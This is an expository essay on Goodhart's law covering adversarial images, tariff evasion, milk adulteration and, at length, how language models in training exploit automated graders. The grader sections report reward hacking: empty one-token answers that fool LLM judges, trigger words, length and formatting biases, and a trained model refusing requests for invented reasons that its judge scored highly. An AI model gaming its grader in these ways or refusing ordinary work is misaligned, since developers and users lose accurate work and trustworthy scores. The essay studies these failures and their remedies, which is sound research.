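Most research on adversarial examples assumes that the attacker starts with a given picture and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that an attacker would want to fool under that restriction, and found no convincing case. A subtle change is sometimes better because it may go unnoticed for longer, but an attacker who can't make one will usually settle for a more obvious one. The table gives some of their examples.

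| Aim | What the attacker has to preserve | A practical method |
|---|---|---|
| Stream a boxing match without permission | Viewers must be able to enjoy it | Crop the picture or film a television screen |
| Send an advertisement past a spam filter | People must be able to read it | Draw a new image from scratch |
| Get a malicious program past a detector | The program must still work | Encrypt or rewrite the code |
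| Get past face recognition and a guard | The face must look real | Wear a good prosthetic disguise |
| Make a self-driving car miss a stop sign | Nothing | Cover the sign or knock it over |

Researchers have made physical disguises that exploit a neural network's peculiarities, including stickers for stop signs and glasses that fool face recognition. Both are visible to people. The stickers take expertise to design and may not work on a different system, whereas anyone can defeat every system by knocking over the sign. The glasses fool only the computer, so an attacker who also has to pass a guard would prefer a prosthetic disguise. A physical disguise must also work from different angles and in different light, which is difficult for a change too small to see.

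The spammer and the pirate are still gaming a classifier, as the supplier of painted rubes did, but they don't need to hide the alteration from people. The pirate's viewers want to watch the match and will put up with an ugly border around it.

Later surveys broadly agree. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) adds that a real attacker usually has to get past a whole system, not just the classifier, and often can't see how the classifier works. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published, supposedly real-world attacks. In some, academics had fooled a working product without malice, and it was unclear who else would have a reason to do so.

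The evidence is similar in network security, where classifiers look for intruders in internet traffic. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites work by Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues, who could not identify a real attacker who had calculated gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point and says that the most practical attacks make simple changes without any knowledge of the classifier.

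These surveys can count only the attacks that somebody noticed and reported, so they may have missed some altered photographs, because the changes are designed to be imperceptible. But the spammer's and the pirate's methods take less effort and already work, so most attackers probably still use them.

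## Answers that satisfy an automated grader

Someone who alters photographs to fool a classifier is searching for its mistakes. An engineer who trains a language model may run a similar search unintentionally. A program called a *grader* scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the grader gives high scores to some bad answers, training can make those more likely too.

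### How a grader trains a model

Here the category is "good answer", and the target property is that the answer is correct or helps the person who asked. People can judge this, but training needs far more judgements than anyone wants to pay for, so engineers automate the test.

For open-ended requests, the grader is usually a *reward model*. People choose which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer, and engineers train a second language model to give each answer a score that predicts those choices. If two answers score *s*₁ and *s*₂, the predicted chance that people prefer the first is 1/(1 + e^(*s*₂ − *s*₁)), so an answer that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred.

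For questions with a known answer, such as maths problems, the grader only has to mark an answer correct or incorrect. The grader may be a hand-written program that compares the answer with a key, or a language model (an *LLM judge*) that reads both.

Engineers can use the marks without changing the model at all. In *best-of-n sampling*, the model writes *n* answers to a prompt and the user gets the one with the highest mark. In *reinforcement learning*, the marks are used to adjust the model's parameters. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of graders' errors, describe a common version. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer gets the weight

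(mark − group average) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose the grader accepts one answer out of eight. That answer gets a weight of about +2.6 and the others get −0.4, so training makes the accepted answer more likely and the rest less likely. If the grader accepted it by mistake, training reinforces the mistake. This is most dangerous on hard questions, where the eight may include no correct answer to compete with it.

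### The true score rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurement of what happens as a language model is optimised further against an automated grader. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took their place. The researchers used its labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against one of these proxies and used the gold model to check whether the answers were getting better.

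They measured the amount of optimisation by the *KL divergence* from the starting model. This is the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become, averaged over the optimised model's answers. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n sampling it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers.

Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence, and set the starting model's true score at zero. Two formulas fitted the true score well:

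best-of-n sampling: *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α reflects how fast the true score rises at first, and β how strongly further optimisation lowers it. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the first formula gives a true score that peaks at 2.5 when *d* = 5 and falls back to zero at *d* = 10. Reaching *d* = 5 by sampling would take about 200 billion answers per prompt, so nobody would reach the peak that way. With a worse grader, for which β = 0.25, the peak is at *d* = 2, which takes only about 150 answers per prompt.

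Under the reinforcement learning formula, the true score returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks, instead of twice that distance. (The formula can't be right very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.) The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so an engineer who looked only at that score would see steady progress.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data both improved true scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point, a common safeguard, had much the same effect as stopping training early.

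Regressional Goodhart can't explain the fall if true scores and errors are both normally distributed, because the answers with the highest marks would still be the best choice on average, like the factory's bluest eggs. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

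The fall also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on people's choices. The formula used for reinforcement learning also fitted those results, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far it is worth optimising with a given amount of data. In their model, true scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the grader learns from *M* comparisons. If all the comparisons are relevant to the prompt, the gain in true score is at most

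σ√(2 × min{KL, log(1 + 2*M*)}).

The logarithm appears because the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit from about 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The peak true score grew roughly with the square root of log *M*. For the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted about as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but growth proportional to *M* or its square root fitted much worse. The tests used only best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers, so they don't show whether the rule holds for reinforcement learning.

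### Full marks for an empty answer

A grader makes a *false positive* when it accepts a bad answer and a *false negative* when it rejects a good one. Some false positives are crude. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed that a model in training had stopped solving problems and was writing only a few words of introduction, which its judge marked as correct. They then gave ten such empty answers, some just a punctuation mark, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. They also gave the judges the correct answer to each question.

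| Judge | Empty answers accepted, average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B, retrained by the researchers | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Newer models have replaced all the general-purpose judges in the table, so the figures are a poor guide to current judges. They do show that larger judges aren't necessarily safer. Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts didn't reliably help. It cut the 72B model's average to 50.9% but raised the 7B model's to 40.4%.

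Removing the question from the judge's instructions helped much more. On one set of school maths problems, the 72B model's rate fell from 87.6% to zero. The judge may have been solving the problem itself and then comparing its solution with the key, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

### Which errors training finds

Gupta and Joshi report that a language-model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on a standard set of maths problems. A rule-based program accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. Training can still work with many such errors if they are random. In one study, the grader gave the opposite mark on 40% of questions, and the trained model still scored 72.0% on a maths test, compared with 75.9% when the marks were correct. A Llama model, however, collapsed when 30% of the marks were wrong.

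Errors that depend on something the model can put in its answer are much worse. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested this by building mistakes into a grader for arithmetic problems. When the grader accepted any answer containing a certain trigger word, the trained model got 0.6% of problems right, compared with 85.6% when the grader made no mistakes. With a different trigger, accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When the trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it, presumably because solving the problem brought more reward. The grader's overall error rate predicted these outcomes poorly.

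False positives can also be harmless. Some programming exercises have incomplete tests that wrong programs can pass. Training a model on these exercises raised its marks by about 8 points but left its accuracy on other tests almost unchanged. The share of false positives didn't grow over 800 steps of training, apparently because the wrong programs had no common feature that the model could learn to reproduce.

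Models also adapt to a grader's false negatives. When a checker rejected correct answers in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese. The Chinese answers were correct, so the model wasn't disguising wrong answers, but it had still changed a surface feature to pass.

### Length, confidence and format

A reward model's mistakes are usually less obvious than accepting a punctuation mark. *BiasReducer* (2026) lists features that can affect a reward model's score regardless of the answer's quality, including length, repetition, formatting, confident language and hedging. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) adds that reward models may favour bullet points even when prose would suit the answer better.

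These features are proxies that the reward model learned from people's choices. Longer answers are slightly more common among the preferred ones, and according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), training against a reward model greatly amplifies this tilt. The features are very easy to fake, because a language model can add another paragraph with little extra computation.

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often prefer a thorough explanation to a brief, vague one, and sometimes ask for more detail, so favouring a longer answer isn't always a mistake. To separate this preference from a bias toward length itself, *One Bias After Another* (2026) used maths answers, which can be shortened or padded without becoming wrong. The padded correct answers averaged 477 words. On this view, a good grader may give long and short correct answers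 different scores, but shouldn't prefer a wrong answer because of its length.

Correcting for length is harder than measuring its effect. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two corrections that made scores depend less on length but made the reward model worse overall at predicting people's choices. On prompts where people wanted the longer answer, its failure rate more than doubled. Removing the reward for length can also push training towards other features that raise scores, most likely flattery and confidence. *One Bias After Another* reports better results from finding and cancelling the part of the reward model's internal activity that tracks length, which closed the gap without reducing accuracy on ordinary answers.

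Models in training don't learn to exploit every bias in a judge. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers deliberately gave judges eight biases. The models learned to exploit six, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two. In another experiment, researchers trained a model against a grader that scored each step of its reasoning. When they reworded the model's answers, 43% of its gain in score disappeared, meaning that much of the apparent progress was in the wording.

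### Rules, ensembles and retrained graders

A rule-based checker is hard to fool because it checks only the final answer, but it's also inflexible. It may, for example, reject "180 minutes" when the reference answer is "3 hours". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that over 99% of the maths answers such checkers accepted were correct, but that the checkers recognised only 86% of correct answers on average. On science questions, they recognised fewer than 60%.

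The researchers used a small language model to recheck answers that the rules had rejected. A model trained this way averaged 57.3% on six maths tests, compared with 55.0% under rules alone, and training took about a quarter longer. They then trained the grading model on examples of good and bad marking. It became more accurate on stored answers, but the model it was grading learned to exploit it, and the best test average was only 55.6%. In these experiments, graders that gave a verdict without first writing out their reasoning were harder to fool.

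Rules can also contain mistakes that a model learns to exploit during training. One checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends testing a checker on many deliberately odd answers before training begins, and looking at the cases where strict and lenient versions of the checker disagree.

Combining several graders helps if they make different mistakes. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), graders that differ from the start of training work better together than graders that differ only in the last stage of training. Some failures remain because every grader shares them. In one test that Gupta and Joshi cite, a panel of nine leading judges made such similar errors that it was about as useful as two independent judges.

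Developers can also train a grader on its known mistakes. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 answers, cut each down to its opening sentence, labelled them as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The result is the retrained judge in the table, which still agreed with people about as well as GPT-4o did. They tested it only on stored answers, not as the grader in a new training run.

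Gupta and Joshi report that another group used a retrained judge in training. This reduced average false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. But a fresh search found new empty answers that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. An extra check can also stop a particular trick. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) that learned to fill its output with complicated text its judge couldn't handle. Adding a style check stopped this.

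If a reliable but expensive grader exists, engineers can use it for some training steps. In the arithmetic experiment, using a perfect grader at every tenth step let a stalled model keep improving, though more slowly than normal. Preventing a collapse required using one at every second step, and the model still kept producing the trigger.

### When the gold model is wrong too

All of this assumes that someone can recognise a good answer. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated Gao's design with a newer gold model, gpt-oss-120b, and small judges trained on its verdicts. When the judges scored answers without reasoning first, the gold score eventually fell while the judge's score rose, as in Gao's 2022 experiment, but the gold score stayed high when the judges reasoned before scoring.

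When the researchers read the answers, they found that the model was refusing requests for invented reasons and adding an assurance that the refusal was appropriate. The gold model scored these answers highly, and so did GPT-4.1, the usual judge of a public benchmark. On that benchmark's creative writing tasks, a small Llama model won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

A rising gold score doesn't prove that the answers are better. The small judges that reasoned had learned from the gold model's written reasoning and may have picked up its blind spots too. The 2022 curves have a similar limitation, because they count an answer as an improvement even if both the proxy and the gold model wrongly score it highly.

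A better grader can't correct a bad description of what to look for, either. Engineers often give a grader a *rubric*, a list of things that a good answer should contain. In one study of medical questions, the share of newly credited rubric items that the answers didn't meet rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak grader. There was no such rise with a strong grader. Yet when other graders compared the answers without the rubric, they preferred those of the untrained model on 78% of prompts. The model had learned to satisfy a rubric that left out much of what makes an answer good.

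### Whether the model wants to pass

A model can write empty answers that satisfy its grader without trying to trick the grader, as best-of-*n* sampling shows. This sampling doesn't change how the model writes its answers, and the model has no information about which one the grader will choose. The true score can still fall as *n* grows, because the grader picks the answers it overrates.

Reinforcement learning changes the model, but selection can explain most of these results too. Suppose the model occasionally writes an empty answer by chance. If the grader accepts it, training makes empty answers more likely, much as weeding made upright barnyard grass more common. Selection also explains why a model may never exploit a mistake in its grader, because training can reward an exploit only after the model happens to produce it.

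Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could. In the reasoning they write before an answer, some recent systems discuss how a program will probably mark the answer and what that program is likely to check. This shows that a system can use information about the test when it chooses an answer. It isn't clear evidence of a lasting wish to pass, because training may have encouraged such reasoning by rewarding the answers that followed it.

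One way to distinguish a habit produced by selection alone from reasoning about how to pass is to change the prompt's description of the grader. The habit should persist, but a model that reasons about how to pass should change its answer to suit the new description. The distinction also matters for repairs, because a model that relies on habit can exploit only mistakes like those training has already rewarded, while a model that reasons about its grader might exploit a new one on the first attempt.

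## What the cases share and where they differ

A supplier who adds melamine to milk knows what the laboratory will measure, whereas a model in training can learn to produce outputs its grader accepts without any information about the grader. Both produce items that pass a test but lack the property the test is meant to detect. Two conditions cover most such cases and help explain why some remedies work better than others.

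### Two conditions

Let *V* be the value of passing the test to whoever controls the item, *F* what one must give up to fake the feature, and *M* what a genuine member of the category must give up to have the same feature.

- *Incentive condition:* passing is worth more than faking costs, so *V* > *F*.
- *Cost condition:* faking costs non-members little more than the feature costs members, so *F* is close to *M* or below it.

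When the incentive condition holds, disguises are profitable at the current reward. The cost condition determines whether changing the reward could eliminate them. A sorter who wants only genuine members to show the feature needs a reward above *M*, so that members bother, and below *F*, so that nobody else does. In Spence's example, such a reward existed for tailored letters until language models brought both *M* and *F* close to zero.

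The milk and customs cases easily meet both conditions. Melamine cost far less than the milk it let suppliers replace with water, and Ford's cheapest seats lacked parts that the real wagon's seats had. Because faking the feature was cheaper than providing it in both cases, any reward large enough to attract genuine members would also have attracted fakes.

How well the Nairobi experiment fits this pattern depends on which phone habit the rule rewards. By the experiment's cost formula, sending ten extra texts a week takes a typical person about 2 cents' worth of effort, while making ten extra calls takes 24 cents' worth. A rule that pays for calls therefore leaves a wider gap between people who already make them and people who would have to start than a rule that pays for texts does.

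For a weed, *V* is the extra chance of surviving and *F* is whatever seed the plant loses by growing upright. Nobody seems to have measured that loss for barnyard grass. For a model in training, *F* is only the reward it could have earned by solving the problem instead.

Altered images meet the cost condition but usually not the incentive condition, because simpler attacks bring the same benefit. The two conditions are therefore consistent with the scarcity of imperceptibly altered photographs outside laboratories, but they don't explain why almost any photograph can be altered this way. That depends on how networks learn, and would be true even if nobody gained from it.

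John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, propose two more general conditions. The proxy must have consequences for whoever or whatever the sorter is judging, and there must be many ways to produce it that are partly independent of the goal. Their example is Hanoi in 1902, where French officials who wanted fewer rats paid a cent for every rat's tail. Rats without tails soon appeared around the city, and some residents bred rats for the bounty.

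The more routes there are to a proxy, the more likely it is that one of them is cheap, so their account suggests why *F* is so often low. They admit that nobody has rigorously tested this link between complexity and failure. The incentive and cost conditions are narrower but easier to check, since they compare measurable prices.

### The seven cases compared

| Case | What produced the disguise | Was the rule known? | Did the target property change? | Who bore the loss | How it came to light | Form of Goodhart's law |
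|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeds | Weeding, over many generations | Not to the plants | No for barnyard grass; rye became a crop | Rice farmers | Botanists' comparisons, then field trials and genomes | Adversarial, without intention |
| Milk | Suppliers adding melamine | Yes | Yes, protein fell | Children and their families | Illness | Adversarial |
| Customs | Ford fitting temporary seats | Yes, but its meaning was in dispute | Depends on the definition | The US Treasury | Specialists compared the vans with Ford's website | Adversarial, on the government's account |
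| Phone scoring | Participants changing their habits | To those who were shown it | Assumed not to | The researchers; in practice, lenders and good customers | Comparison with earlier measurements | Adversarial |
| Job applications | Applicants using language models | Only roughly | No sign of it | Mostly able applicants | Tailoring stopped predicting good reviews | Adversarial, partly causal |
| Images | Researchers calculating gradients | Often, or they used a similar network | No | Hardly anyone so far | Deliberate search | Adversarial, sometimes closer to extremal |
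| Graders | Training or sampling | Usually not to the model | Quality often rose, then fell | Developers and users | A better grader, or people reading the answers | Mainly extremal |

In every case, somebody found the problem by using information that the test left out. More nitrogen readings would not have exposed the melamine, and more letters would not have shown that letters no longer predicted good work. How long a disguise lasts therefore depends a good deal on whether anyone is collecting information beyond what the test uses.

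The people who chose the test often bore little of the loss. Employers lost nothing in the simulated market without letters, and Sanlu's loss from overpaying for watered milk was trivial compared with the harm to children. A sorter in this position has less reason to replace a bad test than one who bears all the harm.

The last column leaves out some variation. Nobody opposed the sorter's goals in the paddy or in most of the training runs, and many applicants who used a language model only wanted help with their writing. Freelancer.com itself supplied a writing tool, much as the factory's manager might have other objects painted blue. The label "adversarial" is most useful where somebody will notice a new check and plan around it.

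### What the remedies cost

A sorter can make faking harder or make passing less valuable. The surest way to make faking harder is to measure the target property directly. When a laboratory separates the protein from a milk sample, honest farmers lose only their share of the test's cost. Occasional measurement may be enough when the problem is mild, as it was for the stalled model in the arithmetic experiment. But direct measurement requires an agreed, measurable target, which customs lacked.

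The evidence for relying on features that are harder to fake is mixed. In the Nairobi estimates, dropping the phone habits that were easier to fake helped with income but not with intelligence. Features that are harder to fake can also shut out honest people who haven't had the chance to acquire them, as happens to newcomers when employers rely on reviews.

A feature that is hard to produce may not stay that way, either. John and colleagues describe birds and fish whose females prefer males with strong red, orange or yellow colouring. Biologists often assume that only a healthy male can produce much of the usual pigment. But some male fish make a different pigment that may be easier to produce, and some male birds have feather structures that make the colour look stronger without more pigment.

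Anticipating the response is the only remedy here that researchers tested by random assignment. Once participants knew the rules, the robust rules in Nairobi held up better than the ordinary ones, but they were slightly less accurate for honest participants. Other versions of the remedy have larger drawbacks. Adversarial training loses more accuracy on ordinary pictures, and a higher cutoff makes some qualified people work harder to pass.

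The case for secrecy is weaker, because its apparent benefit in Nairobi depended on which participants the researchers counted. Secrecy also prevents honest people from learning what to improve or challenging a bad decision. In a commentary published with John and colleagues, the biologist David Haig describes a choice between open criteria, which give candidates more opportunity to cheat, and hidden criteria, which give judges more opportunity to be unfair. He also thinks people may try harder to do excellent work when they don't know how others will judge it, although he cites no experiment.

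Later checks with penalties make a successful disguise less valuable. Suppose an importer that gets caught pays the duty it owed plus a penalty of the same size, roughly the proportions of Ford's settlement. With $3,600 at stake on each van, and ignoring the cost of the seats, the importer gains $3,600 if the disguise goes undetected and loses the same amount if it is caught. The disguise is therefore profitable on average only if the chance of detection is below one half. In general, a penalty of *k* times the duty deters an importer that cares only about money when the chance of detection is above 1/(1 + *k*). For a penalty of nine times the duty, that threshold is one in ten.

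None of the seven cases shows how well such penalties deter. Customs had released most of the entries containing Ford's vans without review, so a penalty, however large, might have seemed unlikely. Heavy penalties are also hard on honest people when the rule is unclear. One court agreed with Ford's reading of the tariff, and an importer that shared this reading could have faced a ninefold penalty for an honest mistake.

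Lowering the reward is simpler. John and colleagues report that, in economists' models of pay, an employer should reward a measure less strongly if workers can distort it. This is one proposed reason why so many firms pay fixed wages. The drawback is that good workers earn no more than bad ones, at least until they are promoted.

### Merging categories

A sorter can also redraw the categories so that there is less to gain from disguise. Sorters usually split a category that fits badly, as the factory worker did when she set up a third category for altered rubes. The legal scholar Fennell argues in *Sizing Up Categories* that combining categories is sometimes better, because people have less reason to manipulate which category they are in if membership brings offsetting advantages and disadvantages.

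Her example is insurance against two risks that tend not to affect the same person. Suppose life cover costs an insurer $900 for a frail customer and $300 for a robust one, while a pension costs $300 for the frail customer and $900 for the robust one. If the insurer sells life cover alone at the average cost of $600, robust customers don't buy it and frail ones have a reason to pass as robust. A combined policy costs the insurer $1,200 for either customer, so neither gains by hiding their health.

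The same approach would have removed the reason for Ford's seats. Suppose importers bring in nine passenger vehicles for every cargo van, all worth $16,000. A single duty of 4.75% would raise as much as the present rates do:

| | Duty at present rates | Duty at a single rate |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger vehicle | $400 | $760 |
| Cargo van | $4,000 | $760 |
| Total for nine passenger vehicles and one van | $7,600 | $7,600 |

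Nobody would then fit a seat to save duty, but honest importers of passenger vehicles would pay $360 more on each one. The change would also defeat the purpose of setting a high duty on trucks in particular.

Fennell suggests making categories more durable as well as larger. If declaring a van as a passenger vehicle had obliged Ford to sell it as one, Ford could have gotten the lower duty only by giving up the customers who wanted cargo space. Passenger vehicles would have kept their lower rate, though customs would still have had to enforce the obligation.

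Merging the classes works for a sorter who doesn't need to tell them apart. But a farmer can't treat barnyard grass as rice, and an employer filling a difficult job still needs to find an able person.

### Why gameable tests persist

People often keep using a test they know is easy to fool, partly because they need to agree with one another. Zack Davis, who wrote the story about the altered rubes, illustrates this with two people who must sort points into the same two groups. They can't share what they see, and each can check only one feature of each point.

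By Davis's probabilities, any one of forty features identifies the right group about 69% of the time. If the two people check different features, they put a point in the same group only about 57% of the time. A forty-first feature identifies the right group 75% of the time, and if both people use it, they always agree. Somebody who could check all forty of the others would be right far more than 75% of the time, but would be of little help to a partner who couldn't check them.

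One of Davis's readers pointed out that the example combines two reasons for using a simple test. A person working alone who could check only one feature would also choose the forty-first. Agreement becomes a separate reason when a more accurate procedure is available to some people but not to everyone who has to apply the rule.

The age of majority is one example. A society wants adults to vote and sign contracts because most of them have enough judgement. Maturity is hard to define and harder to prove to a stranger, but everybody can work out an age from a date of birth. Some fourteen-year-olds have more judgement than some forty-year-olds, so the cutoff predictably excludes mature teenagers. Davis classes this as regressional Goodhart.

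When there is no convenient measurement, people can defer to an authority. American shoppers generally count an egg as Grade AA if the US Department of Agriculture has certified it as such, without learning the definition. Similarly, the employer is the authority on its workers' job titles. "Vice president" once meant somebody who could stand in for a president, but Davis complains that everyone in finance now seems to be some sort of vice president. A grander title costs an employer almost nothing and may please both the worker and the clients.

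Davis connects gaming particularly with categories that an authority assigns. The milk scandal suggests that something else matters more, because suppliers gamed the nitrogen test even though nitrogen is as objective a measurement as age. A date of birth is hard to game mainly because nobody can age faster and official records make lying risky. A sorter who needs a simple test can look for one that is similarly hard to game, although it may still be a poor guide to the target.

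John and colleagues add that whoever gives up a bad test first may be worse off. When Princeton tried to stop its grades from rising, other universities didn't follow. Students began ranking Princeton lower, and it eventually dropped the policy. Everyone might have been better off if all universities had graded more strictly, but one university couldn't bring that about alone.

A poor test can also be worth using if a better one is expensive. Even after the supplier began altering rubes, the factory would have been better off keeping its rule if scans cost more than the mistakes they prevented.

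Some sorters simplify a test more than they need to, which can make it misleading even when nobody is cheating. In another commentary on John and colleagues, the psychologist Wendy Higgins and three co-authors call this simplification "proxy pruning". They discuss a test in which people judge emotions from 36 photographs of eyes. Researchers usually add up the answers and compare the totals of different groups. Yet in a review of many samples, half of the samples fell below the usual standard for whether the items measure the same thing consistently. A single total is convenient to report, and checking whether it means the same thing in every group takes more work.

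### Whether all proxy failures are one phenomenon

John and colleagues argue that a single mechanism connects cases like these with many others, from exam results to drug addiction. Their list also includes Vavilov's weeds. In each case, they say, a *regulator* with a goal rewards or selects *agents* according to a proxy for that goal. An agent needn't be a person. In their account of addiction, the agents are patterns in the brain that compete for influence, and a drug strengthens some of them by acting directly on dopamine, one of the brain's proxies for value.

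They claim only that using a proxy creates pressure for it to drift away from the goal, and other forces may keep it close. A firm that rewards its staff for the wrong thing may lose money until its managers notice or it goes bankrupt, whereas a public body may face no such limit. This fits the seven cases reasonably well, since sorters who bore little of the loss had less reason to act.

The psychologist Bruce Burns points to proxies that don't drift. A hospital may have its doctors choose treatment for heart attack patients by asking at most three yes-or-no questions. The answers are sometimes misleading, but they don't become more misleading as doctors use them, because doctors and hospitals want much the same thing. Burns concludes that the remedy for a failing proxy may be to bring people's goals closer together instead of looking for a better proxy. That could help with suppliers or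 employees, but it doesn't obviously apply to weeds, or to a model that learned to write empty answers through selection alone.

Jakob Kapeller and his co-authors object that many proxies are bad from the start. Scientific publishers earn profit margins of 20–40%, partly because researchers write and review papers for them without pay. High profits are therefore poor evidence that a publisher serves science well, even if the link between the two hasn't weakened over time. The 2% of bleggs in the factory that naturally contain palladium are errors of this kind. An account that unifies the failures involving feedback still doesn't explain these errors.

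José-Miguel Fernández-Dols, a social psychologist, thinks the problem is often the goal itself. He argues that no measure could capture an abstract goal such as justice, and that institutions can survive for centuries because people share the illusion that their measures do. He sees even the rats of Hanoi as a symptom of an impossible plan to build a new France in Asia. The plan included French sewers, which were an ideal habitat for rats. His objection is weak for milk, because chemists can define protein, but it fits Ford's vans well, because the two courts disagreed about what the tariff meant.

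Another objection concerns the word "selection". John and colleagues treat natural selection and a person's choice of actions as analogous, because consequences shape both. Jonathan Bartlett replies that a person can take a step towards a goal before the step brings any benefit, while natural selection can't favour a trait for its future use. If the factory announced that it would check firmness next year, a supplier could start softening rubes at once, but weeds can't adapt to a check that farmers haven't begun.

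Keith Harris, who works on models of animal signals, compares how fast observers change their preferences, how fast animals invest more in a signal, and how fast the cost of producing each unit of the signal falls. Models in which costly signals stay honest usually assume that the unit cost is fixed. If that cost falls faster than investment rises, he expects even costly signals to inflate. Spence's model of the job market also took the cost of a signal as given, but language models later cut the cost of a tailored letter within months.

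Despite these objections, the general claim remains valid as a warning that a proxy needs monitoring when consequences depend on it. The objections cast more doubt on the idea that one mechanism explains what will happen next or what to do about it. John and colleagues acknowledge that existing formal models apply to particular fields, and that it is unclear how the models relate or what a unified model would look like.

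### A general model and its limits

One candidate for what the cases share comes from a 2020 paper by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. They describe the world as a list of desirable features, each with a minimum level. Resources are limited, so at some point getting more of one feature means accepting less of another. True value depends on all the features, while the proxy includes only some of them.

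If a process raises the proxy to its maximum, every feature the proxy leaves out provably ends up at its minimum. If one were still higher, the process could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase something the proxy does count, so the proxy would not yet be at its maximum.

Ford's seats followed this pattern quite closely, as Ford left out one part after another and kept those that safety law required.

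Minimizing the omitted features doesn't necessarily make things worse overall. To show that it eventually would, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assumed a condition called *compactness*. Under this condition, for any level of value, the states within the resource limit that are at least that good, ignoring the floors, form a closed and bounded set. Nobody can therefore keep trading one feature for another forever without dropping below that level.

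In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. His example has two features, *x* and *y*, such as happiness and beauty. True value is *x* + *y*, the limit on resources is 2*ˣ* + 2*ʸ* ≤ 20, and neither feature can fall below zero. The proxy counts only *x*, so maximizing it gives *x* = 4.25 and *y* = 0.

| Starting point | True value at the start | True value after maximizing *x* |
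|---|---|---|
| *x* = 3, *y* = 3 | 6 | 4.25 |
| *x* = 2, *y* = 2 | 4 | 4.25 |

Compactness holds in both rows, but the proxy does harm only in the upper one. In the lower one, *y* reaches its floor before the losses outweigh the gains. The condition guarantees harm only if the floor is low enough, which is why Neth calls it too weak. It is also too strong, because it rules out any measure of value with a lower bound, although proxies can fail just as badly with one.

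Neth replaces it with two conditions. Under *Minimal Balance*, the best feasible state always keeps at least one omitted feature above its floor, so maximizing the proxy can't lead to the best state. *Actual Balance* is stricter. It requires that some omitted feature is above its floor in the starting state, and that every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the starting state. Maximizing the proxy must then lead to a worse state. The example satisfies Minimal Balance from either starting point, but Actual Balance only from the upper one.

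The model also lets us calculate the value of better measurement. The best feasible state has *x* and *y* both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64, so relying on the proxy loses about 2.4 units of value. Measuring and maximizing true value is worthwhile if it uses up less value than that. The factory faces the same choice when deciding when to use the scanner, but for one object instead of a whole policy.

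The model covers only some of the seven cases, though. Neth says that it leaves out strategic interaction and describes only what happens in the long run. It also assumes that the proxy and the omitted features compete for resources. This is reasonable for a seat built to a budget, but painting a rube doesn't use up any vanadium, and altering a photograph of a cat doesn't change the cat. In those cases the damage comes from items that never had the target property, which the model doesn't include.

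Neth considers two ways to limit the harm. Changing the proxy as conditions change can work in theory, but requires measuring the features that were too hard to measure in the first place. Stopping when things start to get worse requires less information, though somebody still has to notice the decline and have the power to stop.
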